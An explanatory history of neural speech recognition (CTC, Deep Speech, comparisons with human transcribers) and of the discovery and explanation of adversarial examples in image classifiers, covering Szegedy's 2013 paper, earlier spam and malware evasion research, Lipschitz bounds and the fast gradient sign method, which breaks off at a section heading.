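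Listing every path works for two frames but not for real speech. One second of audio with 100 frames and a transcript of 14 characters, none of them doubled, has about 3 × 10²⁶ valid paths. CTC instead groups paths by how much of the transcript they have spelled so far. After the first frame of the example, the paths that have spelled nothing have a probability of 0.4, and those that have spelled "a" have 0.6. In the second frame, a path that ends in "a" can come from either group, which gives (0.4 + 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.5. A path that ends in a blank after "a" must come from the second group, which gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The total is again 0.8. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of frames times the length of the transcript.

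Every step is a sum or a product, so backpropagation can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to both the weights and the audio. Attackers later used the gradient with respect to the audio.

Finding the best transcript after training is harder than scoring a given one. Suppose "a" has a probability of 0.4 and the blank 0.6 in each of two frames. Choosing the most probable symbol in each frame would give two blanks, and so an empty transcript, with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. But the probabilities of the three paths that spell "a" add up to 0.64. Recognisers often use a beam search instead, which extends many partial transcripts at once and keeps only the most promising.

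CTC also multiplies the frame probabilities as if the symbols were independent given the audio, so choosing "q" in one frame cannot directly make "u" more likely in a later one. Graves's later RNN transducer adds a second recurrent network that reads the symbols output so far. A joint layer combines the states of the two networks to compute probabilities for the next symbol and for the blank. Outputting a symbol updates the second network's state, and outputting a blank moves the model to the next frame. As in CTC, training sums over all alignments.

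### Phonemes on a small test

Graves, Mohamed and Hinton combined these parts in 2013. They wrote that recurrent networks had so far been disappointing in speech recognition, where deep feedforward networks did better. They tested their own recurrent networks on TIMIT, a small collection of sentences read aloud, whose standard test set has 192 sentences from 24 speakers. The networks output phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, and were scored by phoneme error rate, which is calculated in the same way as word error rate.

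| Network | Weights, millions | Phoneme error, % |
|---|---|---|
| Three simple recurrent layers, CTC | 3.7 | 37.6 |
| One LSTM layer, CTC | 0.8 | 23.9 |
| One wide LSTM layer, CTC | 3.8 | 23.0 |
| Two LSTM layers, CTC | 2.3 | 21.0 |
| Three LSTM layers, CTC | 3.8 | 18.6 |
| Five LSTM layers, CTC | 6.8 | 18.4 |
| Three LSTM layers, transducer | 4.3 | 18.3 |
| The same, starting from pretrained weights | 4.3 | 17.7 |

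The error fell from 23.9% with one LSTM layer to 18.4% with five. Adding layers also adds weights, but size was not the main cause, because a wide single layer with as many weights as the three-layer network had an error 4.4 points higher. Using LSTM mattered even more than depth, since simple recurrent layers with about as many weights gave an error of 37.6%.

The differences near the bottom of the table are less certain because Graves and colleagues ran each experiment only once, on a small test set. The 0.2-point difference between three and five layers and the 0.1-point difference between five CTC layers and the transducer could easily be due to chance. The best result, 17.7%, is more clearly an advance over earlier work. In their 2012 article, Hinton and colleagues listed 20.5% as the best result for a feedforward network on the same test, 21.7% for Gaussian mixtures, and 26.1% for an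 earlier recurrent network.

These networks were end to end in that they learned from audio and phoneme transcripts without a forced alignment. But most recordings are transcribed in words rather than phonemes, and turning phonemes into words requires a pronunciation dictionary and usually a language model. Hinton and colleagues had also warned that improvements on TIMIT do not necessarily carry over to large vocabularies and less controlled recordings. So the 2013 paper showed that recurrent networks could learn alignments but left open whether they could replace a working recogniser.

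### From sounds to letters

A year later, in *Towards End-To-End Speech Recognition with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2014), Alex Graves and Navdeep Jaitly trained a deep bidirectional LSTM to convert recordings of people reading the *Wall Street Journal* directly into letters, without using phonemes. Because English spelling is irregular, the network had to learn much of what a pronunciation dictionary normally supplies.

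Graves and Jaitly also changed the loss, training the network to minimise the expected error of its transcripts. CTC's loss depends only on the probability of the exact transcript, so it does not distinguish a transcript with one wrong word from one that is entirely wrong. If a network assigns a probability of 0.6 to a perfect transcript and 0.4 to one in which a quarter of the words are wrong, its expected word error rate is 10%. Minimising this expected error can favour transcripts with fewer wrong words even when none of them is perfect.

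Without a word list or language model, the network had a word error rate of 27.3%. Restricting its output to a list of permitted words reduced the rate to 21.9%. A trigram language model, which was not trained on audio, reduced it to 8.2%, about 70% lower than the network's rate alone. Combining the network with a conventional baseline system reduced it further, to 6.7%.

Graves and Jaitly obtained the 8.2% by using their network to rescore candidate transcripts from a state-of-the-art hidden Markov system, as *First-Pass Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition using Bi-Directional Recurrent DNNs* (2014) points out. That list of candidates excludes most bad transcripts before the network scores anything, and the complete recogniser still depends on the older technology. The 2014 paper instead uses a search that builds the transcript from the network and a language model alone. The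 27.3% is therefore a cleaner measure than the 8.2% of what Graves and Jaitly's network had learned.

### Deep Speech: more data and a simpler network

Later in 2014, a group at the Chinese internet company Baidu built a recogniser with no hidden Markov model. *Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case and colleagues, 2014) uses a network with five hidden layers, of which only the fourth is recurrent. That layer reads in both directions. It has no LSTM gates because recurrent steps must run one after another, and gates would slow each step. The neurons use ReLU capped at 20 to keep the state from exploding. At each frame, the softmax gives probabilities for the 26 letters, the space, the apostrophe and the blank, and CTC supplies the loss.

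The network spelled by ear. It wrote "bostin" for "boston" and "arther n tickets for the game" for "are there any tickets for the game". A separate language model corrected such errors. The recogniser searched for the text c that maximises

log P(c | audio) + α log P(c in the language model) + β × (number of words in c),

with α and β tuned on separate data. For one set of experiments, the group trained the language model on 220 million phrases from the web, whereas its speech collections typically had at most 3 million utterances. Text is much easier to gather than transcribed speech, so a text-only model can learn names and phrases that never occur in the recordings.

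On the full Hub5'00 test, which contains easier calls from Switchboard and harder ones from a collection called CallHome, Deep Speech had a word error rate of 16.0%. The best previously published result was 18.4%, from a hybrid system trained on about 300 hours of speech, but Deep Speech was trained on 2,300 hours. When trained on 300 hours, Deep Speech had an error rate of 25.9%, practically the same as the 25.8% of a system with Gaussian mixtures and no neural network. Hannun and colleagues also list a hybrid trained on 2,000 hours, with an error rate of 19.9%, but it was a different, weaker system than the one that reached 18.4%. Their comparison therefore doesn't show whether end-to-end training was better than the best hybrid method with equal data.

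Deep Speech's claim to the best published result also depended on the choice of test. On the Switchboard calls alone, it had an error of 12.6%, while two hybrids with convolutional layers had 11.5% and 10.4%. The claim was for the full test, for which neither hybrid had a published figure. Deep Speech did show that a much simpler system could match complex ones if it had enough recordings and enough GPUs to process them.

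In the same paper, Hannun and colleagues write that their system learns to be robust to background noise, echoes and differences between speakers, with no special components for any of these. They created noisy training examples x + ξ by adding recorded noise ξ to clean speech x. They combined many short noise clips because, with only a few hours of noise, the network might have memorised it and learned to subtract it. During some recordings, they also played loud noise through headphones worn by the speakers, to capture how people change their voices when they try to talk over noise.

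To measure the effect of adding noise to the training data, Baidu trained two networks on the same 5,000 hours of speech, only one of them with added noise. Training with noise lowered the word error rate on 100 noisy utterances from 28.7% to 22.6%, while the two networks performed about equally on 100 clean ones. Baidu also compared its full system with four commercial recognisers. On noisy speech, its error rate was 19.1%, against 30.5% for Google's, the best of the four. On clean speech, the two were almost tied. Baidu made the test set, using ten speakers, and the commercial comparison included only utterances for which every system returned some text, 82 of them noisy.

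The noise in Baidu's test came from kitchens, cafeterias and cars. Unlike an attacker's perturbation, it did not depend on the network, so the test measured average error but not worst-case error.

### Deep Speech 2, and where people still did better

Deep Speech 2 applied the same basic approach on a larger scale in 2015. Its best English network has 11 layers, including three convolutional and seven recurrent ones, and about 100 million weights. Amodei and colleagues trained on 11,940 hours of English speech, whereas the standard *Wall Street Journal* training set has about 80. When they varied the amount of training speech, the word error rate on one of their development sets fell from 29.2% with 120 hours to 13.8% with 1,200 hours and 8.5% with the full set.

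At this scale, the recurrent layers no longer needed gates. Amodei and colleagues compared simple recurrent layers with gated recurrent units, which are similar to LSTM. In networks with about 38 million weights, the gated version was more accurate at every depth they tried. At 100 million weights, the error was 7.7% without gates and 7.8% with them, though the network without gates also had more layers. LSTM's large advantage on TIMIT was therefore specific to small networks and little data, or to how researchers trained simple recurrent layers in 2013.

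CTC needs at least one frame for every character, so a network that skips frames to save time can have too few left for the transcript. When Amodei and colleagues shortened the sequence by a factor of four, the error without a language model rose from 14.9% to 18.9%. It fell to 14.8% when they let the network output pairs of letters, which halves the number of symbols in most words. For Mandarin, the network output characters directly from a set of about 6,000, and the group did not need to write a pronunciation dictionary or model the tones separately. For a company that wants recognisers in many languages, avoiding this work is probably a stronger reason to train end to end than a point or two of accuracy.

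Deep Speech 2 still relied on a separate language model, trained on text that was not used to train the network. In a smaller version with seven recurrent layers, the language model reduced the error by about a third, from 14.9% to 9.5%. In one with a single recurrent layer, it reduced the error by a larger share, from 27.8% to 14.4%, which suggests that deeper networks learn more about spelling and word order from the recordings themselves. Deep Speech 2 was end to end from the spectrogram to the letters, but a fixed formula computed the spectrogram, which is a table of how much energy the sound has at each frequency.

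Amodei and colleagues paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to transcribe the test recordings. Two workers transcribed each clip, and the team calculated the human error rate from the better transcription.

| Test speech | Deep Speech 2, word error % | Human workers, word error % |
|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal*, 1992 test | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Audiobooks, clean | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Audiobooks, harder | 13.3 | 12.7 |
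| American and Canadian accents | 7.6 | 4.9 |
| Indian accents | 22.4 | 22.2 |
| Real background noise | 21.8 | 11.8 |
| Simulated background noise | 45.1 | 31.3 |

The network did better than the workers on some clean read speech and much worse in noise, where its error on real recordings was almost twice theirs. Online workers who spend half a minute on a five-second clip are a modest standard, and professional transcribers might have done better. *Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model* (Kingsbury, Saon and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates of 1.3% on the clean audiobook test and 2.5% on the harder one, although Amodei and colleagues had suspected from their read-speech results that a general recogniser had little room left to improve on clean read speech. Scoring rules have changed a little since 2015, but not enough to account for a drop of that size.

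Recurrence has largely given way to attention, which lets a network draw on relevant frames anywhere in the recording. In December 2014, Chorowski, Bahdanau and colleagues replaced the hidden Markov model with two recurrent networks, an encoder that reads the audio and a decoder that outputs phonemes one by one (*End-to-end Continuous Speech Recognition using Attention-based Recurrent NN*). For each phoneme, the decoder uses attention to compute how much weight to give each part of the encoded audio.

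In *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a comparison updated to March 2026, the most accurate open recognisers of English pair a Conformer encoder with a transformer or large language model that produces the text. A Conformer combines attention with convolution. CTC is still used, though Graves and his colleagues designed it for recurrent networks, which have since given way to newer designs. The fastest model on the same leaderboard in September 2026 was a Conformer trained with the CTC loss at IBM by Kingsbury, one of Hinton's co-authors in 2012, and his colleagues.

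## How were adversarial examples discovered?

In December 2013, fourteen months after AlexNet's win, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make AlexNet misclassify photographs by changing them too slightly for a person to notice. The seven researchers came from Google, Facebook, New York University and the University of Montreal, and included Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of AlexNet. They called the altered images adversarial examples and found that images altered to fool one network could also fool others. They also computed a limit on how much a small change to an image can change AlexNet's output. Security researchers had by then spent almost ten years studying how to get spam and malware past classifiers, and one group had published a similar attack three months earlier.

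### Looking for what a network responds to

As Biggio and Roli (2017) recount in *Wild Patterns*, a history of attacks on machine learning, Szegedy's group wanted to see which characteristics of an image a deep network had learned to use, not to find a security flaw. The researchers searched for the smallest change that would alter the network's answer. They expected it to affect the background or the shape of the object, but the changes they found were almost invisible.

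The first half of the paper is about interpretation too. Researchers often studied a neuron by collecting the images that activate it most. Szegedy and colleagues did the same for random weighted sums of a layer's neurons, and the resulting images had as much in common as those for single neurons. The digits for one random sum, for example, all had a similar round stroke at the top. The group concluded that the meaning lies in the layer's outputs taken together rather than in individual neurons, but the evidence is a set of pictures that readers must compare by eye.

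The second half concerns the assumption that a deep network will give the same answer for two nearly identical images. Few people had thought to test this, although researchers had discussed how such networks recognise an object from a new viewpoint.

### The smallest change that alters the answer

Let x be an image whose values all lie between 0 and 1, f(x) the label that the network gives it, and l some other label. The group wanted the change r that solves this problem:

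minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

Here ‖r‖₂ is the L2 norm, and the last condition keeps x + r a valid image. Solving this exactly is too hard for a real network, and a label, like a count of mistakes, gives no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition on the label with the training loss and minimised

c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l),

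still keeping the values in range. The loss falls as the network's probability for l rises, and the constant c determines how heavily the size of the change counts. To find the minimum, they used L-BFGS, a relative of gradient descent that estimates from recent gradients how the slope itself is changing. They repeated the search with different values of c.

To illustrate the effect of c, suppose an image has a single pixel with a brightness of 0.2, and the network gives label l the probability 1/(1 + exp(−10(x − 0.5))) at brightness x. The network therefore chooses l when x is above 0.5, and the smallest change that succeeds is 0.3. With c = 1, the minimum lies at a brightness of 0.72, a change of 0.52. With c = 4, it lies at 0.54, a change of 0.34. With c = 6, the penalty on size is too heavy, and the probability of l reaches only 0.4. The best choice is the largest c that still produces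 label l, which here is just under 5. The paper specifies the smallest such c, which must be a slip.

In this example, the loss curve is convex, with no separate dips where a search could get stuck, so the method finds the exact answer. A deep network's loss is not convex, so L-BFGS may stop at a change that works but is not the smallest. The sizes in the paper are therefore upper limits on the smallest changes.

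Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as lying in "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely finds. Similarly, they point out that the random crops and colour shifts used to train AlexNet do not adapt to the network's weaknesses.

### Photographs that became ostriches

For AlexNet, the group took photographs at random from those it classified correctly and searched for changes that would make it answer "ostrich". The paper shows several of the results, including the differences between the original and altered images, which it magnifies ten times to make them visible. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.006508. Distortion here is the root mean square of the changes,

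√(Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² / n),

where x′ is the altered image and n is the number of values in it. On the usual scale of brightness from 0 to 255, it amounts to less than two levels.

The group reports that it found such an example for every image it tried and every network it studied. One of these networks had about a billion weights and had learned from 10 million unlabelled YouTube images. With a simple classifier added on top, it could recognise cars, but small changes to the images made it miss them. For AlexNet, the paper gives pictures and an average distortion but no error rates.

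The detailed measurements are for small networks that classify MNIST digits. The first three in the table are linear classifiers, which have no hidden layers and differ in how strongly weight decay pulled their weights towards zero during training. Two others each have two hidden layers of sigmoid (S-shaped) neurons. The last puts a classifier on top of an autoencoder, a layer trained to reproduce its own input. The table gives the average distortion needed to make each network misclassify every training image.

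| Network | Training error, % | Test error, % | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak decay | 6.7 | 7.4 | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium decay | 10 | 9.4 | 0.10 |
| Linear, strong decay | 21.2 | 20 | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 | 0 | 1.64 | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 | 0 | 1.54 | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder, 400 neurons | 0.57 | 1.9 | 0.086 |

The two networks with hidden layers were far more accurate than the linear classifier with weak weight decay, yet changes of about the same size fooled all three. Strong weight decay more than doubled the distortion needed to fool the linear classifier, but it then misclassified a fifth of the unaltered digits. The abstract describes the instability as a property of deep networks, but these figures show it just as clearly in networks with no hidden layers.

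A distortion of 0.06 is about 15 brightness levels. This is nine times the distortion for the photographs but much smaller than the random noise the networks could tolerate. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

### Fooling a network with another network's examples

Szegedy and colleagues expected the smallest change that would fool a network to depend on accidents of training, such as the random starting weights. To test this, they gave each network the digits they had altered to fool the others. Each row of the next table is one set of altered training images, and each column gives one network's error on them in per cent.

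| Altered to fool | Linear, weak | Linear, medium | Linear, strong | 100 + 100 | 200 + 200 | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak | 100 | 11.7 | 22.7 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Linear, medium | 87.1 | 100 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 9.8 |
| Linear, strong | 71.9 | 76.2 | 100 | 48.1 | 47 | 34.4 |
| 100 + 100 | 28.9 | 13.7 | 21.1 | 100 | 6.6 | 2 |
| 200 + 200 | 38.2 | 14 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 |
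| Autoencoder | 23.4 | 16 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 |
| Random noise, 0.1 | 5.0 | 10.1 | 18.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Random noise, 0.3 | 15.6 | 11.3 | 22.7 | 5 | 4.3 | 3.1 |

Some of these errors are weak evidence of transfer. The linear classifier with strong decay got 21.2% of the unaltered images wrong, so its error rates of 21% to 25% on four of the sets are barely above its normal rate. The examples made for that classifier fooled the others most often, but they also had the largest distortion. The clearest evidence comes from the two networks with hidden layers, which made no mistakes on the unaltered images or on those with random noise of 0.1. Yet one of them misclassified 6.6% of examples with a distortion of only about 0.06, and the other misclassified 20.3%.

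All these networks had learned from the same 60,000 digits, which might explain why they shared weaknesses. The group therefore split the digits in half and trained three more networks. Networks A and B learned from the first half and had different layer sizes (100 and 100 neurons for A, 123 and 456 for B). Network C had the same layers as A but learned from the second half. This time, the researchers altered the test images. The table again gives errors in per cent.

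| Test images | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Altered to fool A (0.062) | 100 | 26.2 | 5.9 |
| Altered to fool B (0.059) | 6.25 | 100 | 5.1 |
| Altered to fool C (0.058) | 8.2 | 8.2 | 100 |
| Random noise, 0.06 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Altered to fool A, enlarged to 0.1 | 100 | 98 | 43 |
| Altered to fool B, enlarged to 0.1 | 96 | 100 | 22 |
| Altered to fool C, enlarged to 0.1 | 27 | 50 | 100 |
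| Random noise, 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

Network C had an error of 5.9% on examples made for network A, compared with 2.4% on images with random noise of about the same size, so very few examples transferred at the smallest distortion. The researchers then enlarged each change to 0.1 without altering its direction, and network C's error rose to 43%, while random noise of that size caused an error of only 2.7%. (The paper calls this a 40% enlargement, but going from about 0.06 to 0.1 is more than 60%.) Enlarging the changes can fool the second network because the search stops as soon as an image crosses the boundary between two labels in the first network, and the same boundary in another network may lie slightly further away.

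Transfer matters in practice because an attacker who cannot see a network's weights could train a substitute and attack that instead. But the paper tested transfer only on digits, with networks that had no convolutional layers, and reports no transfer figures for AlexNet. A distortion of 0.1 is also about 25 brightness levels, which a person would probably notice.

The researchers only guessed at the cause, proposing that adversarial examples are extremely rare but lie close to almost every test image. They also suggested adding such examples to the training data, which had lowered the test error of a small digit-recognition network.

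### A limit on how much each layer can magnify a change

The paper also uses the weights alone to bound how much a change in the image can alter the scores. Each layer k has a Lipschitz constant Lₖ, the largest factor by which it can magnify the L2 norm of a change in its input. For a layer that computes Wx + b, this is the largest singular value of W, also known as its spectral norm. ReLU and max-pooling never magnify a change. A change of size ‖r‖ in the image therefore alters the scores by at most L‖r‖, where L is the product of all the layers' constants.

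The small "exclusive or" network is simple enough to check by hand. Both neurons in its first layer add the two inputs. Raising both inputs by 0.1, a change with an L2 norm of 0.14, raises both sums by 0.2, a change with a norm of 0.28. No change grows by a larger factor, so this layer's constant is 2. The second layer computes no = 1 − h₁ + 2h₂ and yes = h₁ − 2h₂. Its output changes most, relative to the size of the input change, when h₁ falls and h₂ rises by twice as much, which gives a constant of √10, or about 3.16. The product of the two constants is about 6.3.

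The product is a valid limit, but it is three times too high, because the whole network never magnifies a change by more than 2. In the first layer, h₁ and h₂ both depend on the same sum, so h₁ can never fall while h₂ rises. The second layer therefore never receives the kind of change that it magnifies most.

Such a limit gives a region in which the answer cannot change. If the winning score leads every other score by a margin m, no change smaller than

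m / (√2 × L)

can alter the answer, a condition given in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018). The √2 is there because the winning score can fall while a rival rises. For the input (0, 0), "no" leads by 1, so the guaranteed radius is 1/(1.414 × 6.3), or 0.11. The nearest input at which the two scores tie is (0.25, 0.25), at a distance of 0.35.

Szegedy and colleagues calculated the constants for AlexNet, using Fourier transforms of the filters for the convolutional layers. Their upper bounds for the five convolutional layers are 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11, and for the three fully connected layers 3.12, 4 and 4. They did not go on to work out a safe radius, but their figures allow a rough calculation. The eight bounds multiply to about 793,000, leaving out the normalisation layers. For an invented score margin of 10, the guaranteed radius is

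10 / (1.414 × 793,000) ≈ 0.000009.

The attack's changes were far larger than the guaranteed radius. If the average distortion of 0.0065 is taken over AlexNet's 150,528 input values, the L2 norm is 0.0065 × √150,528, or about 2.5, which is nearly 300,000 times the radius. Even changing one colour value of one pixel by a single brightness level gives a norm of 1/255, or about 0.004, so the guarantee covers no other image that an ordinary image file could store.

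The conclusion holds under different assumptions, although the exact figures change. Including the two normalisation layers, with the paper's formula and AlexNet's settings, would reduce the product to about 280,000 and nearly triple the radius. The calculation also assumes that the bounds apply to pixel values between 0 and 1. If they apply to values from 0 to 255, the radius is 255 times smaller.

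Szegedy and colleagues noted that a small enough bound guarantees there are no adversarial examples, but a large bound does not show that they exist. They proposed penalising large bounds during training. For changes between 0.000009 and 2.5, neither the proof nor the attack showed whether AlexNet's answer could change.

Later work shows how much of the gap comes from multiplying the layers' constants. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) examines the convolutional layers of another trained copy of AlexNet, without normalisation. The product of their constants is about 2,510. The paper also measures how much these layers together can magnify very small changes around each of 500 photographs, and the largest factor is 1.44. Another image might give a larger factor, so the true constant could be higher, but the product seems to be too high by a factor of more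 than 1,000.

The same paper compared a million random pairs of ImageNet photographs and found that the layers' output never changed by more than 0.0073 times the distance between the two images. For small changes to a single photograph in the worst direction, the factor was about 200 times as high. Comparisons between ordinary photographs therefore don't reveal how unstable the network is near each of them. When the researchers altered 50 photographs in their most sensitive directions until AlexNet's classification changed, the alterations needed an L2 norm on the order of 1,000 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. That is about 4 on the 0 to 1 scale, close to the 2.5 in the 2013 attack.

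Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, credit Szegedy's group with the first upper bound on a neural network's Lipschitz constant. They also prove that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Their refined bound accounts for the mismatch between one layer's output and the next layer's most sensitive direction. In an idealised case, it lowers the product by a factor of about π for each ReLU layer between two others. Seven such factors would reduce AlexNet's 793,000 to about 260 and raise the guaranteed radius to 0.03, which is still about 90 times smaller than the attack. The original product is still used as a basic result, and the 2026 review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* lists it.

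### Evasion before deep learning

Biggio and Roli date the study of attacks on machine learning to 2004 and call the common view that it began in 2014 a misconception. That year, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues published *Adversarial Classification*, which treats spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter, a naive Bayes classifier, adds up a score for every word and blocks a message if the total is too high. The spammer looks for the "minimum cost camouflage", the lowest-cost set of changes that gets the message through. Szegedy's group later posed essentially the same problem for images, using the L2 norm instead of a cost per word.

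In one experiment, the filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481. Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that anticipated these additions, and it missed only 93. But they had given this filter the spammer's exact strategy and costs, which the designers of a real filter would have to guess.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter. Their spammer can only send test messages and see which ones the filter blocks. They attacked two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the attack typically needed 23 word changes to get past the first filter and 10 to get past the second. It needed a median of 261,000 test messages for the first and 119,000 for the second, and it never found an initial useful word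 in 16% and 28% of all runs, respectively. Even so, keeping a linear filter's weights secret was evidently not enough to protect it.

Some researchers then hoped that non-linear classifiers would be harder to evade. In early 2013, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack on a non-linear detector of malicious PDF files succeeded for only 0.025% of the files. They suspected that the detector's complicated non-linear function was protecting it. Biggio and Roli explain that the attack suited linear classifiers, and that they wondered what would happen if someone designed one for non-linear classifiers. To find out, they followed the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to its input.

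Biggio, Corona and colleagues worked with Šrndić and Laskov on the attack in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017). The paper first appeared at a conference in September 2013, and the online copy dates from 2017. The attack uses gradient descent to minimise the classifier's "malicious" score g(x) while keeping the file within a fixed distance of the original. Szegedy's group instead chose the wrong label in advance and minimised the distance from the original input. Biggio and colleagues could also add a term that pulls the file towards known harmless examples, which they called mimicry.

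Their PDF detectors counted keywords in each file, and an attacker could add keywords but not remove them. Adding 5 to 10 was almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with as wide a margin as possible. SVMs with a non-linear kernel took somewhat more added keywords to evade. Neural networks with one hidden layer at first seemed much more robust, but this was because their score was nearly flat around most malicious files, which left the attack without a slope to follow. The attack succeeded far more often when it also used mimicry, which moved the malicious file toward resembling benign ones. An attacker who could not see the detector did almost as well by training a substitute on 100 files and attacking that.

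This last result supports Biggio and Roli's claim that their group was the first to demonstrate transfer. They also claim in *Wild Patterns* that the 2013 paper contains the first adversarial examples for non-linear classifiers of MNIST digits, but this claim is less secure. In the paper's MNIST experiment, the attack gradually alters a handwritten 3 until the classifier labels it a 7, but that classifier is a linear SVM. The non-linear classifiers in the paper are the PDF detectors.

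### What the 2013 paper added

Szegedy and colleagues cite none of this earlier research. Biggio and Roli had reason to dispute the credit, but they accept that the two groups made parallel discoveries from different starting points. Szegedy and colleagues submitted their paper on 21 December 2013, and Biggio and Roli's group was three months ahead of them on gradient attacks against neural networks. The general problem of finding the smallest change that evades a classifier was by then nine years old.

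The 2013 paper differed from earlier work in the kind of system it attacked and the size of the changes it made. Earlier attacks had mostly targeted filters and malware detectors, whose designers expected opponents. AlexNet was the leading network design for classifying photographs, and changes that people could hardly see made it misclassify every photograph the group tried. The paper also tested transfer between networks with different layers and entirely separate training data, and it derived a guarantee from a network's weights. It introduced the term "adversarial example", although researchers had long used "adversarial" for this kind of problem.

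*Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* influenced deep learning much more than the earlier work did. Slides for a Carnegie Mellon University reading group in November 2014, available online as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks"*, describe it as the first paper on the subject. In 2024, the organisers of the International Conference on Learning Representations named it runner-up for their first Test of Time award and said it had "helped spawn" the study of attacks and defences (ICLR, 2024). That is fair for deep networks but not for machine learning as a whole.

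Biggio and Roli think the paper also left readers with the misleading idea that an adversarial example should be as close to the original as possible. The smallest change that fools a network is a good measure of its sensitivity, but a real attacker would make the largest change the situation allows, so that the classifier is as confidently wrong as possible. The transfer experiments support their view, since the enlarged changes fooled other networks far more often.

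## Why do accurate networks have adversarial examples?

A network that classifies new photographs correctly must have learned something general about them, yet it fails on near copies of the same photographs. Szegedy and colleagues posed this puzzle in 2013 and offered a tentative answer. Researchers have since proposed at least half a dozen others. Their answer doesn't fit the evidence on how adversarial examples transfer between networks, but most of the later ones are compatible with each other because they describe different parts of the same process. The two with the strongest experimental support are that many tiny changes add up when they all push a score in the same direction, and that networks rely on patterns that do predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse.

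### Rare errors next to every image

Szegedy's group suggested that adversarial images are extremely rare yet "dense (much like the rational numbers)". *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) explains the analogy with a classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative, getting every irrational number right and every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random from a continuous range is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier passes every random test. But every number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, so an attacker can always find an error nearby.

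The analogy doesn't explain why training would produce such a peculiar rule, and it makes transfer hard to understand. If each network had its own isolated errors, an image that fooled one network would rarely fool another. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) raise this objection in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They also altered an image of a handwritten 4 step by step in an adversarial direction and found that wrong labels stayed the same over long, unbroken stretches, so the errors are not isolated points.

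### Many small changes in the same direction

Their own explanation starts from a linear classifier, whose score is the weighted sum w·x. Suppose an attacker may change each input value by at most ε. The change that raises the score most is +ε wherever the weight is positive and −ε wherever it is negative, which gives

w·(x + ε sign(w)) = w·x + ε Σ|wᵢ|.

An image in AlexNet has 150,528 values. If a score is the weighted sum of these values, every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and ε is 1/255, which is one brightness level, then changing each value by ε in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or 5.9. If the score is the logarithm of the odds that the image shows a cat, this can take the probability from 95% to 5%. When the direction of each change is random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is only √150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or 0.015. Changes matched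 to the weights are 388 times as effective, which would explain why networks tolerate random noise much larger than the changes that fool them.

A deep network is not linear, but a ReLU network consists of linear pieces, and designers generally prefer networks that behave almost linearly because they are easier to train. Near a given image, the loss J changes by roughly the dot product of the perturbation and the gradient of J with respect to the image. The gradient then plays the part of w, and the best perturbation under an L-infinity limit gives the altered image

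x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

This is the fast gradient sign method. It needs a single backward pass, whereas the L-BFGS attack of 2013 had to search repeatedly. In the best-known example, Goodfellow and his co-authors attacked GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, by altering a photograph of a panda with ε = 0.007, which corresponds to one brightness level in the scale GoogLeNet uses. The altered picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The philosopher Buckner (2020) reprints the picture in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*.

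On MNIST digits, the method with ε = 0.25 caused a linear softmax classifier to misclassify 99.9% of test images. A maxout network, whose neurons each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong labels. This ε is about 64 brightness levels, so the changes are plainly visible, but people can still read the digits.

The linear account also offers a reason why adversarial examples transfer between networks. An attack succeeds in any direction that lines up well enough with the gradient, and networks trained for the same task share many of these directions because they learn similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits for a maxout network and gave them to two simpler models. When the linear softmax classifier was also wrong, it chose the same wrong label as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. For a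 radial basis function (RBF) network, whose neurons respond only near particular points, the figure was 54.3%. The RBF network was also far less confident, averaging 1.2% confidence on the adversarial digits it misclassified. These comparisons support the linear account, but 54.3% is still well above chance, and Goodfellow and colleagues accept that their hypothesis leaves some of the transfer unexplained. They also found that an average of twelve maxout networks was still wrong on 91.1% of examples made to fool all twelve, which rules out the idea that adversarial examples are quirks of individual networks that averaging would remove.

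### Boundaries that run close to the data

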